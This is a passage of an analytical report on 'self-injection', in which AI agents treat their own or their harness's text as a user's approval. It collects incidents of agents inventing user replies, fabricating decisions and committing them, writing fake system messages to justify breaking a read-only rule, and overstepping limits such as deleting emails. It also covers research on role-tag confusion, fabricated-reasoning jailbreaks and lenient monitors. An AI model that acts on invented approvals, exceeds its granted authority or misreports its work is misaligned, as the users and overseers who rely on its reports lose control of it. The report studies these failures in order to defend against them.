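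### Whether this is really a confused deputy

One may object that a confused deputy needs a second party. In Hardy's example, a user got the compiler to do something the user could not do directly. Here the same agent wrote, read and acted on the text, which looks more like an ordinary mistake.

A clerk who can sign cheques finds an unsigned memo on the desk that reads "pay this invoice", assumes the manager wrote it, and pays. But the clerk wrote the memo the week before, while listing things to ask the manager. The manager still hasn't approved the payment, and the clerk can't supply that approval by writing a memo. Hardy attributed the confused deputy problem to a program having authority from two sources, which doesn't require a hostile user either. An agent has much the same problem if it works on a narrow task with a login that covers everything its user can do.

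The objection is right that self-injection differs from an attack. An attacker can try hundreds of wordings and choose the most valuable target, whereas a stray sentence in an agent's notes has no intended target, so a typical case of self-injection probably does less damage.

Hallucination, the tendency of language models to generate false statements, is only part of the problem. Dwyer's *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026) calls the problem "categorically distinct" from hallucination, which seems too strong. When the agent told Dwyer "that was your message", it made a false statement about the conversation, and most people would call that a hallucination. But the word describes only the statement, not the publishing. Self-injection can also happen without any false statement. An agent's notes may accurately record "next step: delete the old branches" as a plan, and the agent may later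 read the plan as an order.

Invented consent is also easier to check than most invented facts. If an agent claims that a backup exists, somebody has to look for it, but if it claims that the user approved something, the harness can check its own record of what the user typed. That check requires interpretation when the user's reply is ambiguous, but not when the user typed nothing.

Some readers told Dwyer that the real mistake was giving the agent so much access. Dwyer replies that this misses the point, and that after months of use one gets a "feel" for an agent's mistakes and for when to watch it closely. I think the readers have the stronger argument about damage, because an agent with no access to the site could not have published anything, however many messages it misattributed. Dwyer is right that limiting access does not correct the misattribution. But a feel for an agent's mistakes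 is poor protection against this one, which by Dwyer's account appeared several times in one day and then not again for months.

### Approvals that nobody gave

The reports below come from people who noticed something odd and wrote about it. They don't show how often the problem occurs, because nobody counted the sessions without it or the cases users missed. Most involve Claude Code, though Dwyer mentions similar reports about other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website.

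Dwyer's screenshot shows the agent attributing its own message to Dwyer. The agent published with the typos, then fixed them and published again, so there was no lasting harm. The cause remains conjecture. Dwyer first suspected a change in how Claude Code used helper agents. By April Dwyer thought the harness was labelling the model's internal text as the user's, which would explain why the model was so confident. Dwyer became less sure after readers described the same thing in products with other harnesses, and noted that the problem seemed to happen in long conversations near the limit of what the model can read. The agent's own reply is weak evidence about the cause, because it came afterwards and could be a plausible invention.

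On another occasion, Dwyer asked the agent to find cheap flights. It found some and asked whether it should search again for the missing routes. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, writing "That's enough, thanks!" and saying that Dwyer would check the Paris route manually on another site. The agent then stopped, and the only effect was an unfinished search. This is self-injection, because the agent treated its own words as permission to stop. It was not a confused deputy, because stopping early requires no privilege.

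Dwyer's April post adds two cases from other people. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a type of Nvidia processor used for AI, and then claimed that the user had given the instruction. Dwyer does not say whether the machine was torn down. In the other, an agent translating a program into another programming language asked, "Shall I commit this progress?", meaning save the changes to the project's permanent history. Several background commands then finished, and the agent answered its own question with an enthusiastic yes. The user attributed this to the harness, which had presented the notices about finished commands as user input. On this account, the notices arrived where the agent expected a reply, and it supplied the missing words. The explanation fits, but a transcript cannot confirm what happened inside the model.

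A reader's comment on Young's post describes a similar sequence. An agent asked whether it should commit its work and update a file named CLAUDE.md. A notice then appeared that a helper agent had completed an experiment. The next message began, "Yes, please commit", and included a request to make a particular setting the default. The agent had read one file when the user interrupted and objected. It replied that it would disregard the message and had made no changes.

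If it had gone ahead, the effects could have lasted beyond the session. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md as standing instructions for a project, so later sessions would have started with a setting that looked like the user's choice.

Young's own observations are of agents monitoring the training of other models. Between checks, Claude Code would write, unprompted, a message labelled as coming from a human and then act on it. Some of these messages asked it to change how it monitored the training, and it did. Young saw this with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It's hard to say whether these agents exceeded their permission, because someone who leaves an agent to monitor a long process may well expect it to adjust how often it checks. The false message matters more if the user would have wanted to decide on the change.

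One commenter on the post worried that a model under pressure to pass its tests might generate a user message allowing it to skip one, which would remove the conflict between obeying the user and taking the shortcut. None of the logs in the thread shows this happening. It would be difficult to detect, because someone reading the transcript would see an agent that had followed its instructions.

Anthropic has since changed the notices. According to its release notes for Claude Code, messages about background tasks now "explicitly state that no human input has occurred", to stop the agent acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The notes don't describe particular incidents, but they confirm that the company considered invented approvals enough of a problem to fix. The clearer wording does not by itself prevent the model from writing a "yes" after the notice.

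### When the harness supplies the approval

In May 2026 a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported messages in the conversation that the user had never sent. In one example from the forum thread, *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, the agent had offered a choice between options A, B and C, and a message appeared with the Chinese for "I choose B". Other messages read "[Stop]" and "Your previous response was interrupted. Continue from where you left off." The agent responded to these as if the user had typed them.

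Cursor's staff confirmed two faults. The editor added the "continue" message even after the agent had finished its reply, and the agent then kept working. The model also sometimes repeated the tags that mark a user's message. The software did not neutralize these tags, so the model's text could look like a real message from the user. Together, the two faults caused a loop of expensive requests.

The "continue" message made the agent use more of the user's quota, the amount of model use included in the subscription. The user feared that the agent might edit files or commit changes because of a false message, but did not report that it had. The case still meets the extended definition, because the agent had finished the work the user asked for and did not have permission to use more of the quota. The cause is better established than in Dwyer's case, since the software's maintainers identified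 it. Staff later said that the repeated "continue" messages were much less common in newer versions, but that they were still working on the false user messages and could not give a date for a fix.

Sometimes the confused component is the software around the model rather than the model itself. Anthropic's release notes describe a fault in which Claude Code treated two kinds of automatic message as keyboard input: scheduled tasks and webhooks, which are notices that one web service sends to another when something happens. Since the fix, these messages can no longer approve a pending action in auto mode, where a classifier handles most approvals so that the user doesn't have to confirm every step.

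The notes contain no reports of harm from this fault. But it could have let an action through even if the model had correctly waited for an answer, because the harness would have counted a machine's message as the user's. A scheduled task may contain words the user wrote, perhaps a week earlier, but they can't be an answer to a question the agent asked this morning.

A better-documented case comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. A user had started a planning process in which the agent would interview them about a project and write their answers to a file. Other agents would later treat those answers as settled. The tool the agent used to ask its questions was broken, and all sixteen calls returned the words "User has answered your questions:" followed by nothing.

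After each empty result, the agent attributed a specific choice to the user in its reasoning, such as "The user selected 'Keep both versions'". It wrote about a dozen of these decisions to the file, committed it, and gave the user a summary. The confused user asked where the answers had come from, and the agent admitted that it had made up all the decisions. After the user objected, the commit was undone.

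The harness and the model both contributed to the false approval. The tool returned a message that the user had answered, and the model filled in the answer. The model's reasoning is in the transcript, so this case requires less guesswork than most of the others. The agent was probably permitted to make the commit, because saving the decisions was part of its job. The danger was in the next stage, when other agents would have built the product according to choices that nobody had made, with a file of "decisions" to justify each step.

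The study classified this as overselling, meaning that the agent gave a false impression of its success. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of the sessions from a public dataset and severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9%. It did not measure the rate of self-injection.

*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026), an independent guide, points to a public bug report about a model that invents tool output "and even a user instruction" when some of a group of tool calls are cancelled or seem to return nothing. A missing reply from the user can cause similar trouble even when the model invents nothing. Claude Code's question dialogs used to continue automatically if the user didn't respond, so an agent could carry on after a question the user had never seen. Anthropic has since changed the default, and the dialogs now wait unless the user turns on a time limit.

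### Invented text that gained no authority

A developer asked a helper agent to read the open issues in a code repository and report which ones were ready to work on, and told it in several ways not to change anything. Before running any commands, the agent wrote a long argument for committing changes and pushing them to the shared repository. It claimed that the job was a test, that a capable agent would see it had outgrown the read-only rule, and that somebody had deliberately left the write tools available. The agent wrote this text to look like a system message and included an invented name for the test environment.

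The developer searched the repository, its configuration and the issues, and found no copy of the text. The log records the text as the model's own output. After writing it, the agent stopped without calling any tool. The main agent read the result, mistook it for a prompt injection, rightly discarded it instead of obeying it, and did the job itself.

This incident shows that a model can write its own argument for breaking a rule without any outsider's text prompting it. It was not a case of a confused deputy, because nothing happened as a result of the text. The developer suspects that the contradiction between a strict read-only instruction and hundreds of write tools caused the behavior, and that the model had learned the style from examples of attacks in its training data. This is a guess based on one incident. The same words appeared in none of the more than forty other transcripts on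 the machine, and a second attempt at the job ran normally.

If the helper had followed its own argument, the harness would have asked the user to confirm a commit or a push. However, the settings allowed the agent to merge a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes, without asking. There happened to be no open pull requests at the time.

A post on the website of madewithlove, a software company, describes an agent that reads and sorts the writer's incoming email and sends a short summary to the writer's phone. One Sunday the agent reported an email containing a prompt injection, but the writer could find no such email. The only message from around that time confirmed registration for an online conference.

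The log explains most of what happened:

1. The agent looked for its email script in the wrong folder, and the command failed.
2. In about 90 seconds it made more than 25 calls that did nothing useful, such as printing "hello" to check that the shell still worked.
3. It found the script and fetched the email. The result was about 52 kilobytes long, so the harness saved it to a file and gave the model a 2-kilobyte preview.
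4. The preview listed the size of the body as zero, which is normal for an email in several parts. The real content came further down and did not fit in the preview.
5. Gmail encodes the body of an email as a string of letters and digits. The agent ran the usual command to decode it, but it had no encoded body to put in. It supplied an encoded text of its own invention.
6. The decoder worked correctly and returned the invented email, complete with an attack.

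The model wrote the email's text as part of a command, and the text came back as a tool result. Anyone who looked only at the role tag would have concluded that the email came from outside. The invented email also mentioned one of the author's real projects. The conference confirmation didn't mention that project, so the model had probably taken the name from elsewhere in its context.

The agent treated the instructions in the email as a stranger's and warned its user instead of obeying them, which is the correct response to a real attack. The instructions gained no authority, and the only effect was a false alarm. The case falls just outside self-injection because the agent mistook its own text for an outsider's, not a principal's. If it had obeyed the email, it would have been acting on an instruction it had written itself, and anyone searching the inbox for an attacker would have found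 none.

It is unclear why the model invented an attack rather than a newsletter, because the log does not include its reasoning. The author suggests that warnings about prompt injection in the agent's instructions made an attack the most likely thing for it to generate, but admits that this can't be proved.

### Other failures that look similar

Several failures can end with the same deleted branch or published draft. They differ in what the agent gets wrong.

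| Failure | The agent's mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-injection | It treats its own or its harness's text as a principal's permission | An agent writes "Please deploy" and publishes a draft |
| Prompt injection | It treats an outsider's text as a principal's instruction | A hidden line on a web page makes an agent send out passwords |
| Invented fact | It treats its own text as a fact about the world | An agent reports an attack that never took place |
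| Overreading | It takes a real instruction to cover more than the principal meant | An agent deletes branches after misinterpreting a request |

One incident can involve both prompt injection and self-injection. Suppose an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to send a file to a stranger, and writes in its notes that the user wants the file sent. The next day it reads the note and sends the file. The hidden instruction is the prompt injection, and the agent's note is the self-injection. A filter that examines only web pages could not catch the attack on the second day, because the agent is then reading its own note.

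Invented facts can even lead a user to give real permission. therealjhuber, in *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, describes a long session in which Claude Code made up a prompt-injection attack, noticed the error, and withdrew the claim. Within 15 minutes it described another such attack and asked the user how to proceed. The user chose to investigate, and only later asked whether the attack was real. A check on who gave the permission would have passed because the user did make the choice, but they based it on an attack that never happened.

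In the same session, the agent merged a change that a reviewer had blocked. It had issued the merge command in the same batch as the command to read the reviewer's verdict, so the merge ran before it could see the verdict. A bug report on Google's developer forum, *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, describes a similar failure in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The agent asked whether it should proceed and edited the file in the same response, while writing in its reasoning that it was awaiting confirmation. Both agents acted without waiting for approval, rather than mistaking some text for approval, so labelling the text more clearly would have made no difference.

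Overreading starts from a request that a principal actually wrote, and the dispute is over how much that request allowed. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour includes an agent that deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction and another that tried to change a live database. The company attributes these incidents to overeager models taking initiative their users did not intend.

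Overreading and self-injection can be hard to tell apart once the harness has compacted a conversation. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails. The likely explanation is that the inbox was too large for the model to read at once, and that the instruction to wait was lost when the harness shortened the context.

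If so, the agent had a real request without its original limit. No text falsely granted permission, so this was not self-injection. It would have been if the summary had stated that Yue wanted the emails deleted. The two versions might differ by only a few words, and an investigator would need to see the summary to know which one the agent had.

SmarterArticles also reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon. In 19.2% of the study's test runs, agents exceeded the authority their users had granted. That figure includes overstepping for any reason, so it doesn't show how often agents did so because they mistook their own text for the user's.

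## How text loses track of its author

When an agent obeys its own "Please deploy", the model may have misread a message that the harness labelled correctly, or the harness may have passed the message on without recording who wrote it. Researchers have measured both faults, though mostly in experiments about attackers and safety checks. Few of these experiments involve an agent misreading its own text, so they only partly explain self-injection.

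### Writing style can outweigh a role tag

Someone reading a play can tell who is speaking from the names in the margin, or can guess from how each character talks. Language models often seem to guess even when the speakers are labeled.

Ye and colleagues measured this with a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally for each token. They trained it on passages of web text, placing each passage under five tags in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words stayed the same, the probe could learn only the difference that the tags made inside the model. In ordinary conversations, user messages have user tags and also sound like users, so a probe trained on them could have learned to recognize either the tags or the style.

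They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored an average of 85% as reasoning, while the user's messages and the final answers scored 5% or less. When they removed every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation under user tags, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as the user's words, so its style had more effect than the conflicting tag. Since the probe had learned only the effect of tags, a reasoning style must produce much the same internal state as a reasoning tag.

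The pattern held in the other models they probed: gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Across 200 real conversations per model, text in the style of a user scored between 76% and 88% as a user's, even when it was tagged as tool output, as web pages are when an agent reads them. In a related weakness, the model represented a passage less as system text the later it came in the context, and inserting system tags made no difference. This casts some doubt on reminders that a harness inserts under the system role late in a conversation, although a developer could train a model specifically to notice them.

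To test whether the confusion affected behaviour, Ye and colleagues added fabricated reasoning to harmful requests. Another model wrote this reasoning in the target model's style, concluding that the request was allowed. They tested gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5 on 313 requests. The bare requests and standard attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time, while the fabricated reasoning succeeded about 60%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models were not weighing the argument. When the researchers rephrased the fabricated text to keep its argument but remove its style, success fell from 61% to 10%.

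Success also rose with the probe's score. Among 626 attempts, the group that the probe rated least like the model's own reasoning succeeded 9% of the time, and the group rated most like that reasoning succeeded 90% of the time. In a separate test, an agent read web pages containing a command to upload a private file. The command was always the same, but changes in the surrounding text affected how much it registered as a user's. The agent obeyed 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest.

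All the deceptive text in this study came from outside the model under attack, so Ye and colleagues did not test whether a model mistakes its own earlier output for a user's message. Their result makes that mistake plausible, because "Please deploy" sounds like a user, and a model that goes by style might read it as a user's words even under the assistant tag. The result also suggests that a model may treat an agent's saved notes as conclusions it has already reached and not examine them again, whatever tag the harness gives them, because the notes usually sound like its reasoning. The study did not test this directly either. Most of the invented approvals that users have reported involve Claude models, whose internal states outsiders can't probe.

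### Whether the confusion causes the failure

Mogford, who professionally tests AI systems for weaknesses, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with one consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. Mogford then asked whether the probe measures what makes an attack work or only something correlated with it.

Two attempts to find out were inconclusive. Mogford first pushed the model's internal state along the direction that the probe reads, without changing any text, and this hardly affected the attacks. But pushing it along a direction chosen to change the model's compliance also had little effect, so the method was too weak to settle the question. Mogford then replaced the internal state for the whole fabricated passage with the state from its rephrased version. The attacks' success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size reduced it just as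 much. The tests used only 16 harmful questions.

One of the original study's authors replied that the probe was only a measuring instrument, and that the causal evidence comes from the agent experiment, where the command stayed fixed and only the surrounding text varied. Any other explanation would need a factor that responds to both real tags and false claims about who is speaking, and that also affects obedience. Such a factor would be hard to distinguish from the perceived role. The argument seems sound for that experiment but is weaker for the fabricated reasoning, as the author concedes, because rephrasing a passage changes many things at once.

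The dispute may not matter much to an agent's designer. Whichever internal variable is responsible, the model acted on the text in these tests even though the tag was correct.

### Newer models and the tags they do notice

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. The tool results included planted text that imitated both the wording of a user's message and the formatting that separates one message from the next. In a simple set of tasks involving email, calendars and similar tools, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the false request more than 95% of the time, and Gemini did so 72.5% of the time.

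They also used AgentDojo, a standard environment for testing prompt injection, to compare each false request with the same request from the real user. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the requests when they came from the user and 29.7% when they came from a tool result, so it refused most of them, at about the same rate for both sources. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out 34.8% of the requests from the user and 22.0% of those from a tool result. These tests passed all text to the model, whereas a product may filter out imitation formatting first.

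To separate the cues, Edelman and colleagues showed models a conversation, picked a few words from it, and asked whether those words came from a tool result. Some conversations had misleading content and no false formatting, while others had false formatting around random web text. Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never wrong about misleading content but often wrong about false formatting, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. Training Qwen3.5-27B to resist one kind gave it little or no resistance to the other.

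A model can correctly identify who wrote a piece of text by finding the last real message marker before it and reading the role after that marker. This works because real message boundaries use reserved markers that ordinary text can't contain. But in normal training data, the markers, formatting and style all point to the same author, so a model can do well in training by relying on any of them, and nothing in training favors the markers.

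Models do register tags to some extent. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical text in an assistant, user or system message and compared the internal states of 25 downloadable models. In 13 of them, the internal state clearly distinguished the assistant message from the other two. Only seven could also identify which messages were their own. Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, answered "you" with a probability of 77% for text under the assistant tag and at most 7% for text under the other tags.

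The tag also affected what some models did. In one game, a message announced that its writer had chosen a secret number, so the model had to work out whether to wait for a guess or make one. Li and colleagues could change which role the model took by editing the internal tag that distinguishes the model's own messages.

The model gpt-oss-20b appears in both this study and the work on writing style. It recognised its own messages when the wording was identical and only the tag differed, but it followed the style when style and tag disagreed. An agent's stray "yes, go ahead" can create that disagreement, because the harness may label it as the assistant's while it sounds like the user's. In the identical-wording test, the text under the assistant tag need not have come from the model, so these models were recognising the label. They would be misled if the harness applied it wrongly.

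### Agents that check their own work

An agent asked to recheck a mistaken approval may not catch the mistake. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own.

They asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions such as code changes and emails on scales for correctness or risk, in three formats:

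- In the baseline, the action appears inside a user's message in a new conversation, with no sign that the model produced it.
- In the previous-turn format, the action appears as the assistant's earlier message, and a user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

For code, the researchers could compare the ratings with test results. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen working change gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when rating its own code in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Most of the drop came from GPT-5 rating broken code too highly.

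The effect was larger in some safety tests. In one, a planted comment had led the model to write insecure code, and the model was five times more likely to approve that code when it was presented as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but at 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Equally large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason didn't reliably help.

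Telling a model that it wrote the code had little effect. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model, another model or nobody as the author. Placing the code in the assistant's turn was also not enough to produce the bias in the coding tests. Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's code in the formats that presented the code as its own. The bias was strongest when the model had generated the action itself, so the model must respond to something about its own output beyond the label. A developer who tests a self-checking agent on a fixed set of examples from other sources would probably miss the problem.

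These results suggest that an agent that has written "the user has agreed" may accept that claim too readily when it is then asked "Are you sure you may do this?" It would be judging its own statement in the previous-turn format, which made models more lenient than the baseline did. However, Khullar and colleagues did not test judgements about permission, and their tasks were much shorter than a typical coding session.

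Their remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation and ask about it there. This takes more compute than a follow-up question, which can reuse computation from the existing conversation. A new conversation works well for asking whether code is safe, since the answer depends mostly on the code. But to judge whether the user asked for a deployment, the checker needs the user's actual messages, because the agent's summary could repeat the mistake.

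### How an "unverified" marker disappears

In the cases so far, the text reached the model with a correct tag. The harness can also erase the record of who wrote the text before any model reads it, usually while saving space.

Suppose a planning agent writes that an action is authorized, and the harness correctly marks this as an unverified claim. A summarizer and then a memory component shorten the message before it reaches a monitor, another model that approves or refuses actions. Hu's *Silence Is Endorsement* measures what happens when this shortening removes the marker but keeps the claim.

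Hu wrote 40 actions that would be fine with real permission but risky without it, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. Each monitor saw every action with each of four notes. One note contained no claim about permission, and another read "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized". A third read only "this action is authorized", and the fourth put "VERIFIED" in front of that sentence. The table shows the average rate at which five of the eleven monitors approved the risky actions.

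| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Marker removed | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Writing p for the approval rate under each note, Hu defines two effects:

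Δ(status) = p(marker removed) − p(marked unverified)

Δ(claim) = p(marker removed) − p(no claim)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the first is 54.9 percentage points and the second is 35.8. The second is arguably the fairer measure of a bare claim's effect, because the word "unverified" also acts as a warning and lowers approval below the level for no claim at all. Even by that measure, an unsupported sentence had a large effect. Without the marker, the monitors treated the claim almost exactly like a verified one. Mistral-7B approved everything that mentioned authorization, so removing the marker could not raise its approval rate.

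Hu removed the words "Planner-Agent asserts that" along with the status marker, so the shortened note showed neither the claim's author nor its status. Naming a source was a poor substitute for stating the status. In a further test, Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky actions when the claim was labeled "requester-reported", against 16% when it was labeled "unverified".

Ordinary components removed the marker with no attacker involved. Summarizers lost its meaning in 10% to 13% of cases, and memory components in 36% to 90%, depending on the model. One component produced "Reset the CEO's password and send the new password, as per authorization." When Hu ran the whole chain, the three monitors at the end approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with at most 5% when the marker was intact.

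A better summarizer kept the wording about verification 98% of the time, up from 59%, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summary tended to state the authorization first and leave the caveat to a sentence at the end, where it had less effect on the monitor's decision. Instructing monitors to require verified permission worked for some models, made one worse, and led another to refuse legitimate requests. The marker also led Qwen2.5-14B to refuse every harmless request in the test of the full chain.

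Most of these monitors are small models, and none is among the strongest of 2026, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current products. Even a stronger monitor couldn't recover a marker that an earlier component had deleted. Hu proposes storing the status in a separate field attached to the claim, which the monitor would read directly, but the study does not include such a system.

### Memory that turns suggestions into decisions

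Text can also lose its author in long-term memory, where the harness often merges many old entries into a few new ones. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) treats this as a separate failure and counts an entry as upgraded if it drops the source that limited the original and presents the content as the user's fact, preference, decision or standing rule. If an agent once suggested weekly backups and the merged entry reads "the user wants weekly backups", an agent in a later session has no way to tell that the user never said so.

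Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that this kind of failure occurred in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Labeling each stored entry with how much weight its source deserved eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions. However, a model has to assign the label when it writes the entry, and it could choose the wrong label or a malicious document could manipulate it.

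Trust labels also need a rule for merging. If a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything that went into it, one web page can make an entire session untrusted, including the user's own instructions. If it takes the highest, text from the web page is trusted as much as those instructions. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately, or tracking the source of each claim. Both add work for the harness.

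*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own experience, distinguishes permission to store something from "activation authority", the stored item's right to influence a later decision. An agent may be entitled to save an observation. The trouble comes when the agent later treats the observation as evidence, the evidence as an instruction, and the instruction as a rule for using a tool. Each reuse can look reasonable, and the original note may be accurate and harmless. In this report's terms, activation authority is a kind of influence, because the note does not expand the set of effects the agent can cause.

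### Limits that compaction leaves out

A summary can also enlarge a permission by leaving out its limits. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues studied this in OpenCode, a public harness for coding agents, in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). OpenCode compacts a conversation by asking the model for a summary, in a prompt that has the user role although the user didn't write it. It then starts a new context with the summary and an instruction to continue, neither of which the user wrote.

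In one set of tasks, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the opening message. The summary prompt explicitly asked the model to keep any constraints, but on average the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The losses add up because the model writes each summary from the one before, and nothing restores a missing rule. Models ranged from 0.51 missing rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

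Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. The summaries lost 6.2% of the users' statements about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. One likely reason is that the agent can reread its files to see what it is building, while an instruction like "don't touch the payment code" exists only in the conversation. In an earlier test, *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), far fewer of the users' side constraints survived, only about 17%. Salle and colleagues note that the earlier test used mostly smaller models and artificial cut-off points.

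When a summary loses a limit, this leads to overreading, as it probably did with Summer Yue's inbox, but it can also set up self-injection. If the summary drops "wait for my word before deploying" but keeps the agent's own "next step: deploy", the agent's plan is the only remaining statement about deployment, and it appears under a heading with an instruction to continue. The study doesn't show that agents then break the rule more often. In its cheating cases, the cheating began before the first summary.

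### An instruction passed to another agent

A harness can misstate authorship even when it copies every word faithfully. Many agents delegate work to a subagent, a second run of a model with a context of its own. A simple case might go like this:

1. A user asks the main agent why a nightly report is late.
2. The main agent decides to involve a subagent and writes "restart the reporting database and run the job again".
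3. The harness starts the subagent and gives it that sentence as the user's message.
4. The subagent issues a command to restart the database.

The user asked for an explanation and never mentioned a restart. In the subagent's context, however, the restart request is tagged as coming from the user. The subagent read the tags correctly and followed the instruction.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same difficulty for the classifier that approves actions in auto mode. The classifier judges each action against the user's messages. A subagent receives the main agent's instruction as its user message, so the subagent's tasks "look fully authorized". Auto mode therefore runs the classifier at both ends of the handoff between the two agents.

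The outbound check runs when the main agent tries to delegate, while the classifier can still see the real user's messages and can recognise the instruction as the agent's own choice. In the example, it could compare the restart with the question about the late report and refuse the delegation. A vaguer instruction, such as "sort out the late report", might pass this check, and the subagent might then come up with the restart itself. The classifier also checks the subagent's actions, but it compares them with the vague instruction, which by then has become the request.

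The return check runs when the subagent finishes. It is mainly meant to catch a subagent that started with a proper task and then read a web page or file containing a prompt injection. The classifier reviews everything the subagent did. If it finds a problem, the harness puts a warning at the top of the results and passes them to the main agent.

The check on the way out is stronger because a refusal stops the subagent from starting, regardless of the main agent's conclusions. The check on the way back only adds a warning to the main agent's context, which works only if the model acts on it. There is a case for this milder response, since discarding the results would waste useful work after every false alarm. But the return check examines actions, so it may miss an invented sentence in the subagent's report, such as "the user has approved the restart".

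### Why a role tag cannot serve as an unforgeable reference

Role tags are hard to forge in the narrow sense that a well-built harness reserves the real markers for itself, so text from a web page or from the model can only imitate them. Edelman and colleagues point out that the software running the model always has a record of the role it assigned to each message. They train a probe to detect which role the model has inferred, and raise an alarm when it differs from the assigned one. The method worked very well on their tests of false user messages in tool results. A similar probe might reveal when a model mistakes its own "yes" for a user's, but they did not test this, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

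A role tag is weak because it has an effect only if the model responds to it. If the model instead infers the author from the text's style, the harness will run the resulting tool call like any other unless it makes a separate check. In an object-capability system, by contrast, a compiler that receives the text "(SYSX)BILL" in place of a reference can't write to the file, however badly the compiler is written.

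Writing the author's name into the text is even weaker. Shah and Kathrotia describe a test in which one planted line giving a false source defeated a simple check on most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The evasion stopped working when the checker matched each tool result to a call the harness had actually issued, instead of relying on the source stated in the result.

A tag also carries much less information than a reference. A user tag covers a whole message and doesn't specify which database the agent may restart, or whether it may restart one at all. Better training could help models read tags more reliably, which would prevent some cases of self-injection. It would not have helped the subagent with the reporting database, because the harness had put the main agent's sentence under the user tag.

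## What capabilities can and cannot prevent

A subagent that receives "restart the reporting database" under a user tag will probably try to restart it, however well it reads tags. Whether it succeeds depends on its access, which object-capability designs control. These designs limit the damage when a model mistakes who wrote a sentence, but they don't make it any better at recognizing the writer. The argument for them has a short proof, though a real harness can easily break its premises. Even when every premise holds, an agent can still misuse authority that someone properly gave it.

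### Why text cannot enlarge an agent's authority

Suppose that a harness gives its agent nothing but object capabilities. The argument then has four premises:

1. The agent can cause an effect only through an unforgeable reference that permits that effect.
2. Writing text creates no reference.
3. A new reference reaches the agent only through a principal's grant, or through attenuation of a reference the agent already holds.
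4. Attenuation never adds authority.

It follows that no text the agent writes can enlarge its authority, whether the text is a plan, a summary or an invented "yes".

Let A(t) be the agent's authority at step t of the loop, as a set of effects such as "read the draft" or "publish to the blog". Let G(t) be the effects that grants add during that step, where every grant happens outside the model. Then

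A(t+1) ⊆ A(t) ∪ G(t)

To see why, take any effect in A(t+1). Every effect needs a reference, so the agent holds one that permits this effect. If it already held that reference at step t, the effect was in A(t). Otherwise the reference is new. Since text cannot create references, it came either from a grant or from attenuating a reference the agent already held. A grant puts the effect in G(t). Attenuation adds no authority, so the effect was already in A(t). The formula uses ⊆ rather than = because authority can also shrink, for instance when a reference expires.

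Induction extends this from one step to a whole session. The claim is that after n steps

A(n) ⊆ A(0) ∪ G(0) ∪ … ∪ G(n−1)

The claim holds for n = 0 because there have been no grants and A(0) contains itself. Suppose it holds for n. The next step adds at most G(n), so A(n+1) lies within the union of A(0) and the grants G(0) through G(n), which is the claim for n + 1. If nobody grants anything during a session, the agent finishes with no more authority than it started with, however many approvals it has written to itself.

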